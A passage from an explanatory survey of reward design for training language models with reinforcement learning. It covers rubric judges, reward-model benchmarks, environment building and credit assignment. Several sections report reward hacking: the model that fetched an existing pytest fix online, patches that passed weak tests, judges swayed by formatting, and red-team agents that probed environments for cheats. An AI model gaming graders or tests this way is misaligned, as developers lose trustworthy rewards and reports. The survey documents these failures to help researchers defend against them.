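*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to questions about images. Where a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model finds the value in the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the response. For other criteria, a judge gives no credit, half credit or full credit. The judge can't see the image, because it might work out the answer itself and give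 credit for something the response never stated. If the response fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, the reward is 0.

This raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with checking final answers alone, depending on the training data. Yu and colleagues picked the best saved version of each model by its results on those same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. The gain is modest given the considerable added complexity, but the tasks already had checkable answers, so rubrics had less to add.

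Mechanical checks can also provide the reward for training an AI judge. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that reads an attempt at a programming task and predicts whether it succeeded, earning +1 if its verdict matches the result of the unit tests and −1 otherwise. For 91.3% of the training data, the test results were the only labels, with no written reasoning to imitate. Such a judge could grade attempts for which nobody has written tests, but it also learns to approve incorrect attempts that pass the tests it was trained on.

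### Judges guided by written principles

A judge has the most freedom when it gets only general principles. Anthropic introduced the best-known method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a short list of written principles, and rewrote them. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of new answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle from the list. These AI comparisons replaced human labels for harmfulness. Anthropic fitted a reward model to them, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and ran reinforcement learning against it.

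Principles make the goal easy to change. A developer who wants a less preachy model can edit a sentence and have the judge relabel everything overnight, instead of retraining raters. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't settle hard cases, so the judge relies on its own interpretation of "harmful". Human raters would interpret the word differently, and their disagreements would at least show the developer that the principle is ambiguous. A single judge may interpret it the same way every time, so the developer might not notice the ambiguity.

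Some of a judge's errors are random, however. When Liu and Wang averaged five judgements from the same judge, its accuracy on preference benchmarks rose from 68.1% to 73.5%, probably in part because averaging breaks ties.

Judges are also sensitive to the order of the answers. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the order chosen at random. It kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. This produced 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

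Developers now also use principles one step earlier, to guide rubric writing. Li and colleagues gave their rubric writers principles about clarity, scope and whether a grader could check each criterion. The principles then shape the goal only through the criteria, which a person can read before training starts.

### Mixing rewards in one model

General-purpose models need several of these rewards. In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, mechanical checks scored answers to reasoning problems and the reward models scored answers to general prompts, with the language reward added to both. DeepSeek scored each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, so it didn't matter that a maths check and a helpfulness model use different scales. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek included the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training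 with them could lead to reward hacking.

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, combines verifiable rewards with the model's grades of its own work. Pass-or-fail checks cover mathematics, code and logic puzzles, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). For tasks such as creative writing, the model compares pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. Rules and tests still grade the tasks that are easy to verify. For harder-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek prepared training data with rubrics, and the model being trained also acts as the judge. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answers together. According to DeepSeek, this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

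DeepSeek also stopped mixing the rewards in a single final stage. It trained more than ten specialist models, each with prompts and rewards for its own field, such as mathematics or programming. The final model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the specialists would give to each token. Its loss is a weighted sum of its differences from the specialists, so developers still have to choose the trade-off between fields, but they set it through those weights instead of through a combined reward.

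Using one model as both writer and judge removes the need for a separate grader, and the judge improves as the writer does. DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning makes its scoring robust, but its description of the method gives no comparison with a separate judge. One weakness is that a model that gives a wrong date because it learned it that way will probably accept the same date when it grades the answer, whereas a human rater or a different model might catch the error.

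## Testing a reward model or judge before training on it

Before a full training run, developers can check for a bad grader by testing it on stored answers and then in a short training run. Both tests take less compute than a full run.

### Held-out comparisons

The simplest test uses human comparisons that the developer kept out of the reward model's training data. *Accuracy* is the share of these comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. High accuracy shows that the model can predict the raters' choices on new comparisons, but not that those choices were right, because any bias the raters share is also in the test labels.

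Label noise also limits the accuracy a reward model should reach. If each rater is right about 84% of the time (the earlier estimate for InstructGPT), a flawless reward model would match a single rater's choice in about 84% of pairs. A model that reached 90% would have to be predicting some of the raters' mistakes.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on where the answers it compares come from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of public comparisons and comparisons between the policy's own answers. Another reward model stood in for the human raters. The reward model trained only on public comparisons ranked 76% of public pairs correctly, but 59% of pairs written by the policy. The 59% figure is the relevant one for reinforcement learning, where the reward model grades only the policy's own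 answers. Reward models that did well on public pairs but badly on the policy's answers gave poor results in training and tended to cause reward hacking.

### Agreement with experts

To test a judge, developers have experts grade a sample of answers and count how often the judge agrees, but a small sample is weak evidence. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), two experts reviewed 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on medical criteria and found no errors. But a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would show no errors in a sample of 50 about one time in 13. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave the same verdict on only 81.5% of a set of 454 criteria. If every criterion has a right answer, at least one model was wrong on each of the remaining 18.5%.

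A judge can also agree with experts for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points.

Lai and colleagues compared two open judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on a set of human comparisons with written reviews. Their accuracy was almost the same (74.1% and 74.7%). But when the judges chose the right answer, Qwen3-14B's reasons failed to match the reviewers' 40% of the time, and RRM-32B's failed to match 59% of the time. The researchers also used each judge to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of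 the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Across all the judges used for training, a judge's accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of the model trained on it. Counting a verdict as correct only when its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to 0.95. That figure comes from a handful of judges, and Gemini 3 Pro condensed the reviews and decided which reasons matched. Still, reading a judge's explanations takes little effort and can expose a problem that doesn't show up in its accuracy.

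### Benchmarks of hard pairs

Many held-out pairs are easy, so researchers collect difficult ones into public benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used one, with pairs of better and worse answers in chat, reasoning and safety. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used for training.

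*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, instead of the 50% it would score with two answers. The six subjects are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties, which are questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On ties, a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

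Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The best was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but 66.3% on following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a short program could check perfectly. In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), it still outscored newer systems such as Auto-Rubric, which grades with rubrics and scored 82.3%.

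Lai and colleagues report 93.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they split each question into three pairs. A judge that gets 93% of pairs right would get all three right only about 80% of the time if its mistakes were independent, so scores per pair aren't comparable with scores per question.

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts well how it will perform in one use, *best-of-N sampling*, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87.

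The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. In training runs with 17 reward models, very low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, because they had been built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

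When a judge works from rubrics, the rubrics need testing too. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. In many of them, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The table shows how often three of the judges picked the better answer.

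| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. Five systems for writing rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they wrote matched none of the human ones. In one case, a user asked what 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that made up a 3% rate.

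This gap is probably larger than in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead judges. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical tasks, rubrics that a model wrote from expert answers worked as well as the clinicians' rubrics. Even good criteria don't guarantee good verdicts, since judges using human rubrics sometimes noted that an answer broke an essential requirement and preferred it anyway.

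### Changes that should not matter

A developer can also change something irrelevant and see whether the score moves. For example, padding an answer without adding information shouldn't raise its score. RM-Bench tests this systematically. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), it measures whether a reward model notices small differences in content and still finds the better answer when length, formatting and style vary. In the hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces these scores:

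| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first model does worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, which its 67.6% average doesn't show, so style often outweighed content. The newer models do much better, but the two in the table are the same size and still differ by 16 points on the hard level, so the choice of starting model matters too. A good result covers only the changes that someone thought to test, and a policy may find others during training.

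### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy gives a good, fair or poor answer to a prompt, each about a third of the time, and almost never gives any other answer. Two reward models score the possible answers as follows.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
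|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Almost never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good | One time in three | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Fair | One time in three | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Poor | One time in three | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Nonsense | Almost never | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both models rank all ten pairs correctly and use the full range from 0 to 1. The policy's average reward is 0.50 in each case, but the good answer has an advantage of 0.30 under the first model and only 0.01 under the second. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, the same training step raises the good answer's share from 33.3% to 36.7% under the first model but only to 33.4% under the second.

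Razin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. The minimum time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the *reward variance*, the average squared distance of the policy's rewards from their mean. In the example, the variance is 900 times smaller under the second model, so this minimum is about ten times longer.

An experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model confirmed the effect. A reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.11 improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones, including one that correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers but had a variance of 0.63. Variance also depends on the policy. The second reward model in the table would work well for a policy that often wrote both excellent answers and nonsense.

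Developers can measure the variance with little compute by scoring a few answers per prompt before training. Some training algorithms divide the rewards for each prompt by their spread, which would make the two reward models in the example equivalent. But dividing by the spread also magnifies any random errors in the scores.

Some errors in the scores do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows for a simplified policy that a wrong score for an answer matters little if the policy almost never writes that answer. An error can even help when a policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones. Accurate scores may first push such a policy towards the mediocre answers, where it can get stuck, and scoring those answers too low avoids this. In one experiment, a model had to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier than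 the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, but giving credit only when it followed both taught it both.

Shang and colleagues then adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that were probably harmless. They trained four language models with 13 reward models and found that the adjusted measure usually predicted the results better. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

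### A short training run

A short training run tests the grader with the policy, prompts and algorithm that the developer will use. The developer has to score the result with something other than the grader, such as experts, a stronger judge or tasks with known answers. Rising reward isn't enough, because reward also rose in the run by Lai and colleagues that collapsed. A good result shows that the grader can improve this policy at first, but not that it will remain reliable under heavy optimisation. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, some less accurate reward models gave faster gains early on, but the gains levelled off sooner. A very short run could therefore favour the wrong reward model.

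Plesner and colleagues made an unusually broad comparison of this kind, using more than 11,000 GPU hours. They screened 52 language models as judges and chose 12 to train policies with. The medical tasks came from HealthBench, and the legal and financial tasks came from PRBench, a similar set with rubrics written by experts. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but only the largest was trained on the legal and financial tasks.

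Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as reference judges. They graded the trained policies, and the researchers also measured how well each training judge agreed with them on whether answers met the criteria. The measure of agreement, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses criteria that an answer meets or credits ones it doesn't. These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench:

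| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.33 |

GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more than Grok 4.20 did, but produced a much worse policy. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with them equally well, but one led to one of the best policies and the other ruined the model, a failure Plesner and colleagues could not explain. Very low agreement was still a useful warning. LFM2 24B, which had very low agreement, barely improved the largest policy and damaged the smaller ones. The smallest policy's score fell from 0.29 to 0.03, and its answers shrank to about one token.

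Agreement can mislead partly because F1 counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights them. The training algorithm also uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt. If a judge wrongly credits every answer to a prompt with meeting the same criterion, its agreement falls, but the error doesn't change what the policy learns.

Grading with Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $0.45 for Gemma 4 26B. Most of the difference comes from the price per token. A run of 100 training steps grades 96,000 answers, which would cost about $12,800 with Opus 4.6 and $43 with Gemma 4 26B. Averaged over all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 0.01 below the best policy in each comparison.

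This doesn't show that a developer can pick a cheap judge in advance, because Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well policies trained with it did. They never trained a policy with one of the costly reference judges, so nobody knows whether that would have worked better. They also didn't repeat runs under controlled conditions, so some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.46 may be due to chance. All four authors list an affiliation with Handshake AI, which supplies training data and so has a commercial interest in this kind of training.

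The study didn't test for reward hacking either. With every training judge, the average answer on the legal and financial tasks grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra length was useful detail or a way to get higher scores.

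## Building the tasks and environments in which reward is earned

A grader needs attempts to score, and a model that edits files or operates software needs surroundings in which its actions have effects. In early 2026, Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked 18 people at AI developers and specialist startups how they build these surroundings. In their usage, the *environment* is the set of actions open to the model, together with whatever determines the effects of those actions, such as files or a simulated application. A *task* is a prompt that states a goal, plus a grader that scores the attempt. (In reinforcement learning theory the environment includes the reward, and usage in the industry varies.)

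One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. For example, a task might ask for a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. A code repository is often used for only one task, because setting up another repository takes little work.

### A bug fix taken apart

When programmers fix a reported bug in a public project, they usually submit the change as a *pull request*, often with tests showing that the bug is gone. A builder can turn the pull request into a task by restoring the code from before the fix, giving the model the bug report as its prompt, and hiding the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 such tasks. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others already pass and should keep passing. The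 reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

A prompt's wording partly determines which skill the task trains. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), the data company Turing built calendar tasks that models completed about 90% of the time when the prompt gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. Training on the version with identifiers would teach a model little about working out which calendar a user means.

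A task's environment matters as much as its prompt and tests. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that had to fix an old bug in pytest, a testing tool. The model had internet access, so it installed a newer version of pytest and looked there for the fix. The prompt and tests described a repair task, but the environment also let the model earn the reward by finding a fix someone else had written.

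The grader determines which repairs count as correct. In one SWE-Gym task, a model's patch to the data library pandas passed every test even though it ignored an option called `into`, because no test used that option.

The mix of tasks determines how much each skill affects the average reward. If nine tasks in ten are bug fixes and one is spreadsheet work, raising the pass rate on bug fixes by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the average reward, and the same rise on spreadsheets adds 0.1. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on office tasks laid out in a grid of 11 industries by 12 types of task, with the mix of file formats matched to statistics on real professional work.

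### From a piece of work to a usable task

Builders start by choosing the work that tasks will represent. For code, they can filter existing records automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a pipeline that kept 21,336 of 450,000 pull requests, or fewer than 5%. It kept only those with a clear description and tests that failed before the fix and passed after it.

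Office work rarely comes with tests that check the result. *WorkGenesis* (2026) describes turning documents, templates and other by-products of real jobs into 20,000 tasks. The startup Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. Constantin (2026) reports in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* that another company, micro1, buys operating procedures, project histories and records of how teams made decisions.

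The builder then fixes the starting state, so that differences in reward come from the model's actions, not from changes in its surroundings. Xiaomi's developers built local imitations of office software and ran each attempt in a separate copy that they could reset. AI agents filled the workspaces with files and database records, and another agent checked that names, totals and dates agreed across them. For code tasks, the developers deleted later versions of the project and any build logs or cached files that might reveal the solution. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many people who build environments have an AI model write a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training.

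The prompt has to describe the same result that the grader checks for, so it helps to derive both from one source. In Xiaomi's security tasks, the model must trigger a particular known bug in a program. A crash alone doesn't show that the model triggered the right bug, because a complex program can crash in dozens of ways. The grader therefore compares the type and location of the crash with the original error report, and the prompt gives the type and location from the same report. For office tasks, code checks facts such as database values, and a language model judges open-ended content. Further checks penalise changes to files that the task didn't involve.

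Running the reference solution through the grader shows that the reward is attainable, but not that someone with only the prompt could earn it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports on nine environments in which every tested agent failed but the reference solution passed. The reference solution would also have passed if the grader had required a function name known only to whoever wrote the solution. This is why one founder told Barber and Denain that if the model never solves a task, a second person needs to solve it without seeing the reference solution.

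Xiaomi's developers used AI agents for a related check on the rewards in coding tasks. One agent attempted each task four times. An auditor then read the attempts, judged which were correct, and compared its verdicts with the rewards. A correct attempt with no reward suggested that the tests were too strict, and a wrong attempt with a reward suggested that they had missed an error.

The interviewees consistently said that robustness against reward hacking was the most important sign of quality, and a founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking. Xiaomi's developers had a dedicated agent try to cheat in the finished environments, starting from tricks they had already seen. It found many others, so they blocked those too and ran the agent again, repeating the process until it couldn't cheat in any of the environments. A policy may still find a shortcut that this agent missed,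 so the developers kept auditing attempts during training.

### Setting the difficulty

Many developers have the model attempt each task several times and calculate each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which every attempt failed from the first step. The reward stayed at zero until the developers switched to an easier starting task. They now check that early attempts at a task get different results before they trust a run.

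If the model passes a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the chance of getting both passes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For eight attempts, *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives 99% at a pass rate of 50% and 34% at 5% or 95%. The same formula gives the other figures here:

| Pass rate | Chance of mixed results in 8 attempts | In 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64 | 12% | 64% |
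| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. That minimum is low, since at one success in 64, most groups of eight attempts would contain no successes and teach the model nothing. But a single success suggests that the task is possible, and the pass rate should rise as the model improves. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because training on the easier ones can help the model learn to solve the hardest.

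The same person suggested retiring a task at a pass rate of about 70%. The formula doesn't explain that figure, since groups of eight still have mixed results 94% of the time. A better reason may be that the model has more left to learn from harder tasks. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) points out that grader errors also matter more as the model improves. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct attempts and makes no other mistakes. When the model solves a task half the time, about 5% of the recorded failures are actually correct. When it solves the task 98% of the time, 71% are, so most of the attempts that training discourages are correct.

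Developers measure difficulty before training by having the model try each task. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes making at least five attempts at each desktop or web task and keeping the tasks whose scores varied. Five attempts are too few to find the rare successes that Barber and Denain's interviewees were looking for. With pass-or-fail scoring, a model that passes a task 5% of the time would fail all five attempts 77% of the time, and the task would be dropped. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept tasks with pass rates of 20–50%, also tested bands of 10–30% and 40–60%, and found that having a filter mattered considerably more than its exact limits. Pass rates change as the model learns, so ZAYA1's developers filtered their tasks again between the major stages of training.

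Long tasks may be so hard that the model almost never completes one. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gave each attempt partial credit equal to the share of the grader's criteria it met. *RLVP* (2026) proposes scoring the steps as well, with a bonus for running tests and a penalty for destructive commands, so that attempts can earn different rewards even when they all fail. As with other hints, a badly designed bonus could change the goal, for instance by teaching the model to run tests over and over.

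### Why a good pass rate is not enough

A task can have an ideal pass rate and still reward the wrong attempts. To look for such errors in SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues had two AI models examine every check in the tests that a fix had to make pass. When a check seemed to require something that wasn't in the bug report or the code, an agent wrote a different fix that followed the report and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a check that rejected a reasonable fix. In one case, the tests relied on a private function that the report didn't mention.

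These errors were most common in tasks that looked hard. In a training set of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved contained such an error, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to one bug report raised the model's passes from zero to seven in eight attempts.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on either the original set or an audited set of the same size and similar difficulty. Over three runs with each set, the model trained on the audited set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two outside programming tests. Replacing only the never-solved tasks gave no such gain, because the model had learned almost nothing from them. The faulty tasks that it sometimes solved did more damage. They accounted for a fifth of the groups that had mixed results, and in those groups the reward could favour whichever fix happened to match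 an unstated detail.

Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the AI verdicts, and both agreed with those verdicts on 33, so the 55% may be somewhat too high. But human labels from a separate project showed a similar contrast between never-solved and sometimes-solved tasks.

Tests can also be too lenient. About 26% of the distinct patches that passed in the audited set were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these made no detectable difference to the trained model, though most of the wrong patches still earned a reward after the change. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an AI audit of three other collections, all public sets of command-line tasks. The audit rated only 36%, 10% and 3% of the tasks in these sets free of faults, and the most common fault it reported was a lenient grader. It sometimes misses faults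 and sometimes reports faults that don't exist.

Faults on this scale help explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees called quality control the bottleneck. One founder said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried that contractors might just be using language models to do the work.

### From mathematics to office work

The first tasks were in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said mathematics may now be shrinking as a source of tasks, and a founder said training on it improves other skills less than training on code does. Demand has grown for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides from a brief.

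Tasks are also getting longer. In Ritchie and colleagues' office tasks, a successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. Programming tasks are moving beyond isolated bug fixes. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine a code editor, a browser and a copy of the chat program Slack, where a simulated colleague can ask for a change halfway through the task.

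Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that build environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Older suppliers of human-labelled data, such as Surge AI and Mercor, also sell environments. AI developers build their own too, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Engineers usually build the software, while accountants, doctors or lawyers describe the work, write solutions and say what the grader should reward.

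### Whether skills carry over

Better results on new tasks from the training environment don't show that a model has learned a general skill. Surge AI points out that these tasks share the tools and grader of the training tasks, so a model that exploits quirks in the tools or grader will do well on both. Testing the model in a different environment is more informative.

Ritchie and colleagues, who work at Surge AI, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering:

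| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 new tasks from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. This suggests that it had learned to check its work, which is useful in both office work and programming. But the result comes from a single training run. Before reinforcement learning, the model was also trained to imitate 3,000 attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, which may account for some of the gain. The researchers also did not test whether the same amount of training on programming tasks would have helped more.

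*Corecraft*, an earlier study from Surge AI, trained a model in a simulated customer-support company. The model's pass rate on new tasks in that environment rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, with smaller gains on two outside benchmarks. Surge AI sells environments, so it benefits from such findings.

An environment may not need realistic content to teach a general skill. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes training models to search for information in fictional worlds generated by simple rules. The worlds shared no facts with reality, yet the models got better at real-world search.

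Skills learned in one environment don't always carry over to others. Liu and Sjoqvist discuss work by Xi and colleagues, who found that agents trained in BabyAI, a simple simulated world, did poorly elsewhere. Xi and colleagues attributed this to the agents' reliance on a list of valid actions shown at every step. To avoid this kind of dependence, Xiaomi's developers varied both the tasks and the *harness*, the program that connects the model to its tools.

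Most of this evidence still comes from benchmarks, which can miss what goes wrong in a real job. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol to produce as many desk lamps as possible in five shifts, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds and two people in Cairo whom it directed by chat message. They then built a simulation from a record of the job. In the simulation, the model delivered one lamp per trial on average and repeated its real mistakes, such as buying too few stands. They built the simulation to test models, but developers could use the same method to make training tasks from failures they have seen in real work.

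## Estimating value and assigning credit to single steps

If a model writes a 4,000-token solution and gets the answer wrong, the reward of 0 doesn't show where the mistake was. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. Knowing each token's advantage would solve it, but in practice they have to estimate the advantages.

The direct way to estimate the value at some point in an attempt is to have the model finish the attempt many times from there and average the grades. If half the continuations succeed, 100 of them give an estimate with a typical error of 0.05. Doing this at every token of one 4,000-token attempt would take 400,000 continuations. Developers therefore either train a critic to predict these averages or use a cruder estimate that needs no critic.

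### Training a critic

A critic is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that gives one number at every token. Each prediction needs a target. A *Monte Carlo* target is the return that the attempt went on to earn. *Temporal-difference learning* instead takes its target from the Bellman equation, using the immediate reward plus the critic's own discounted prediction for the next state. The gap between this target and the current prediction is the temporal-difference error:

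δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

Suppose the critic gives a value of 0.5 before a step and 0.9 after it, with no reward for the step and γ = 1. The error is 0.4. If training reduces the error by a tenth, the earlier value rises to 0.54. With a Monte Carlo target, an attempt that ended in success would have raised it to 0.55. Temporal-difference learning can update the value before the attempt ends, but it learns from a prediction that may be wrong. Researchers call learning from such predictions *bootstrapping*.

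### From values to advantages

The same choice comes up when the critic's values are turned into advantages for the policy. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues combine the two approaches with a setting λ between 0 and 1:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

At λ = 0, a step's advantage is its own temporal-difference error. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is the actual return minus the value before the step. Take an attempt with three steps, a final reward of 1 and γ = 1:

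| Step | Critic's value before the step | Advantage at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0, the three advantages add up to 0.75, which is how much the attempt's reward exceeded the critic's initial forecast, and each step gets credit only for its own share of that amount. At λ = 1, each step also gets credit for everything that happened after it, including luck.

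This benefit of λ = 0 depends on the critic being right. Suppose the true value after step 2 is 0.5, so that step 2 achieved nothing, but the critic always gives 0.9. At λ = 0, step 2 gets an advantage of +0.4 every time the model takes it. At λ = 1, it gets +0.5 in the half of attempts that succeed and −0.5 in the half that fail, which averages to the correct value of zero. The estimate at λ = 0 has a *bias*, an error that remains however many attempts the model makes, while the estimate at λ = 1 has high *variance*, because single attempts scatter widely around the right answer. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful, because more data reduces variance, but bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

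They also point out that the temporal-difference errors are exactly the rewards an agent would receive under reward shaping if the designer used the critic's values as the potential. At λ = 1, the potential-based terms that shaping adds cancel over the attempt. At a lower λ, later terms count for less, so they don't fully cancel, and the critic's errors can affect what the policy learns.

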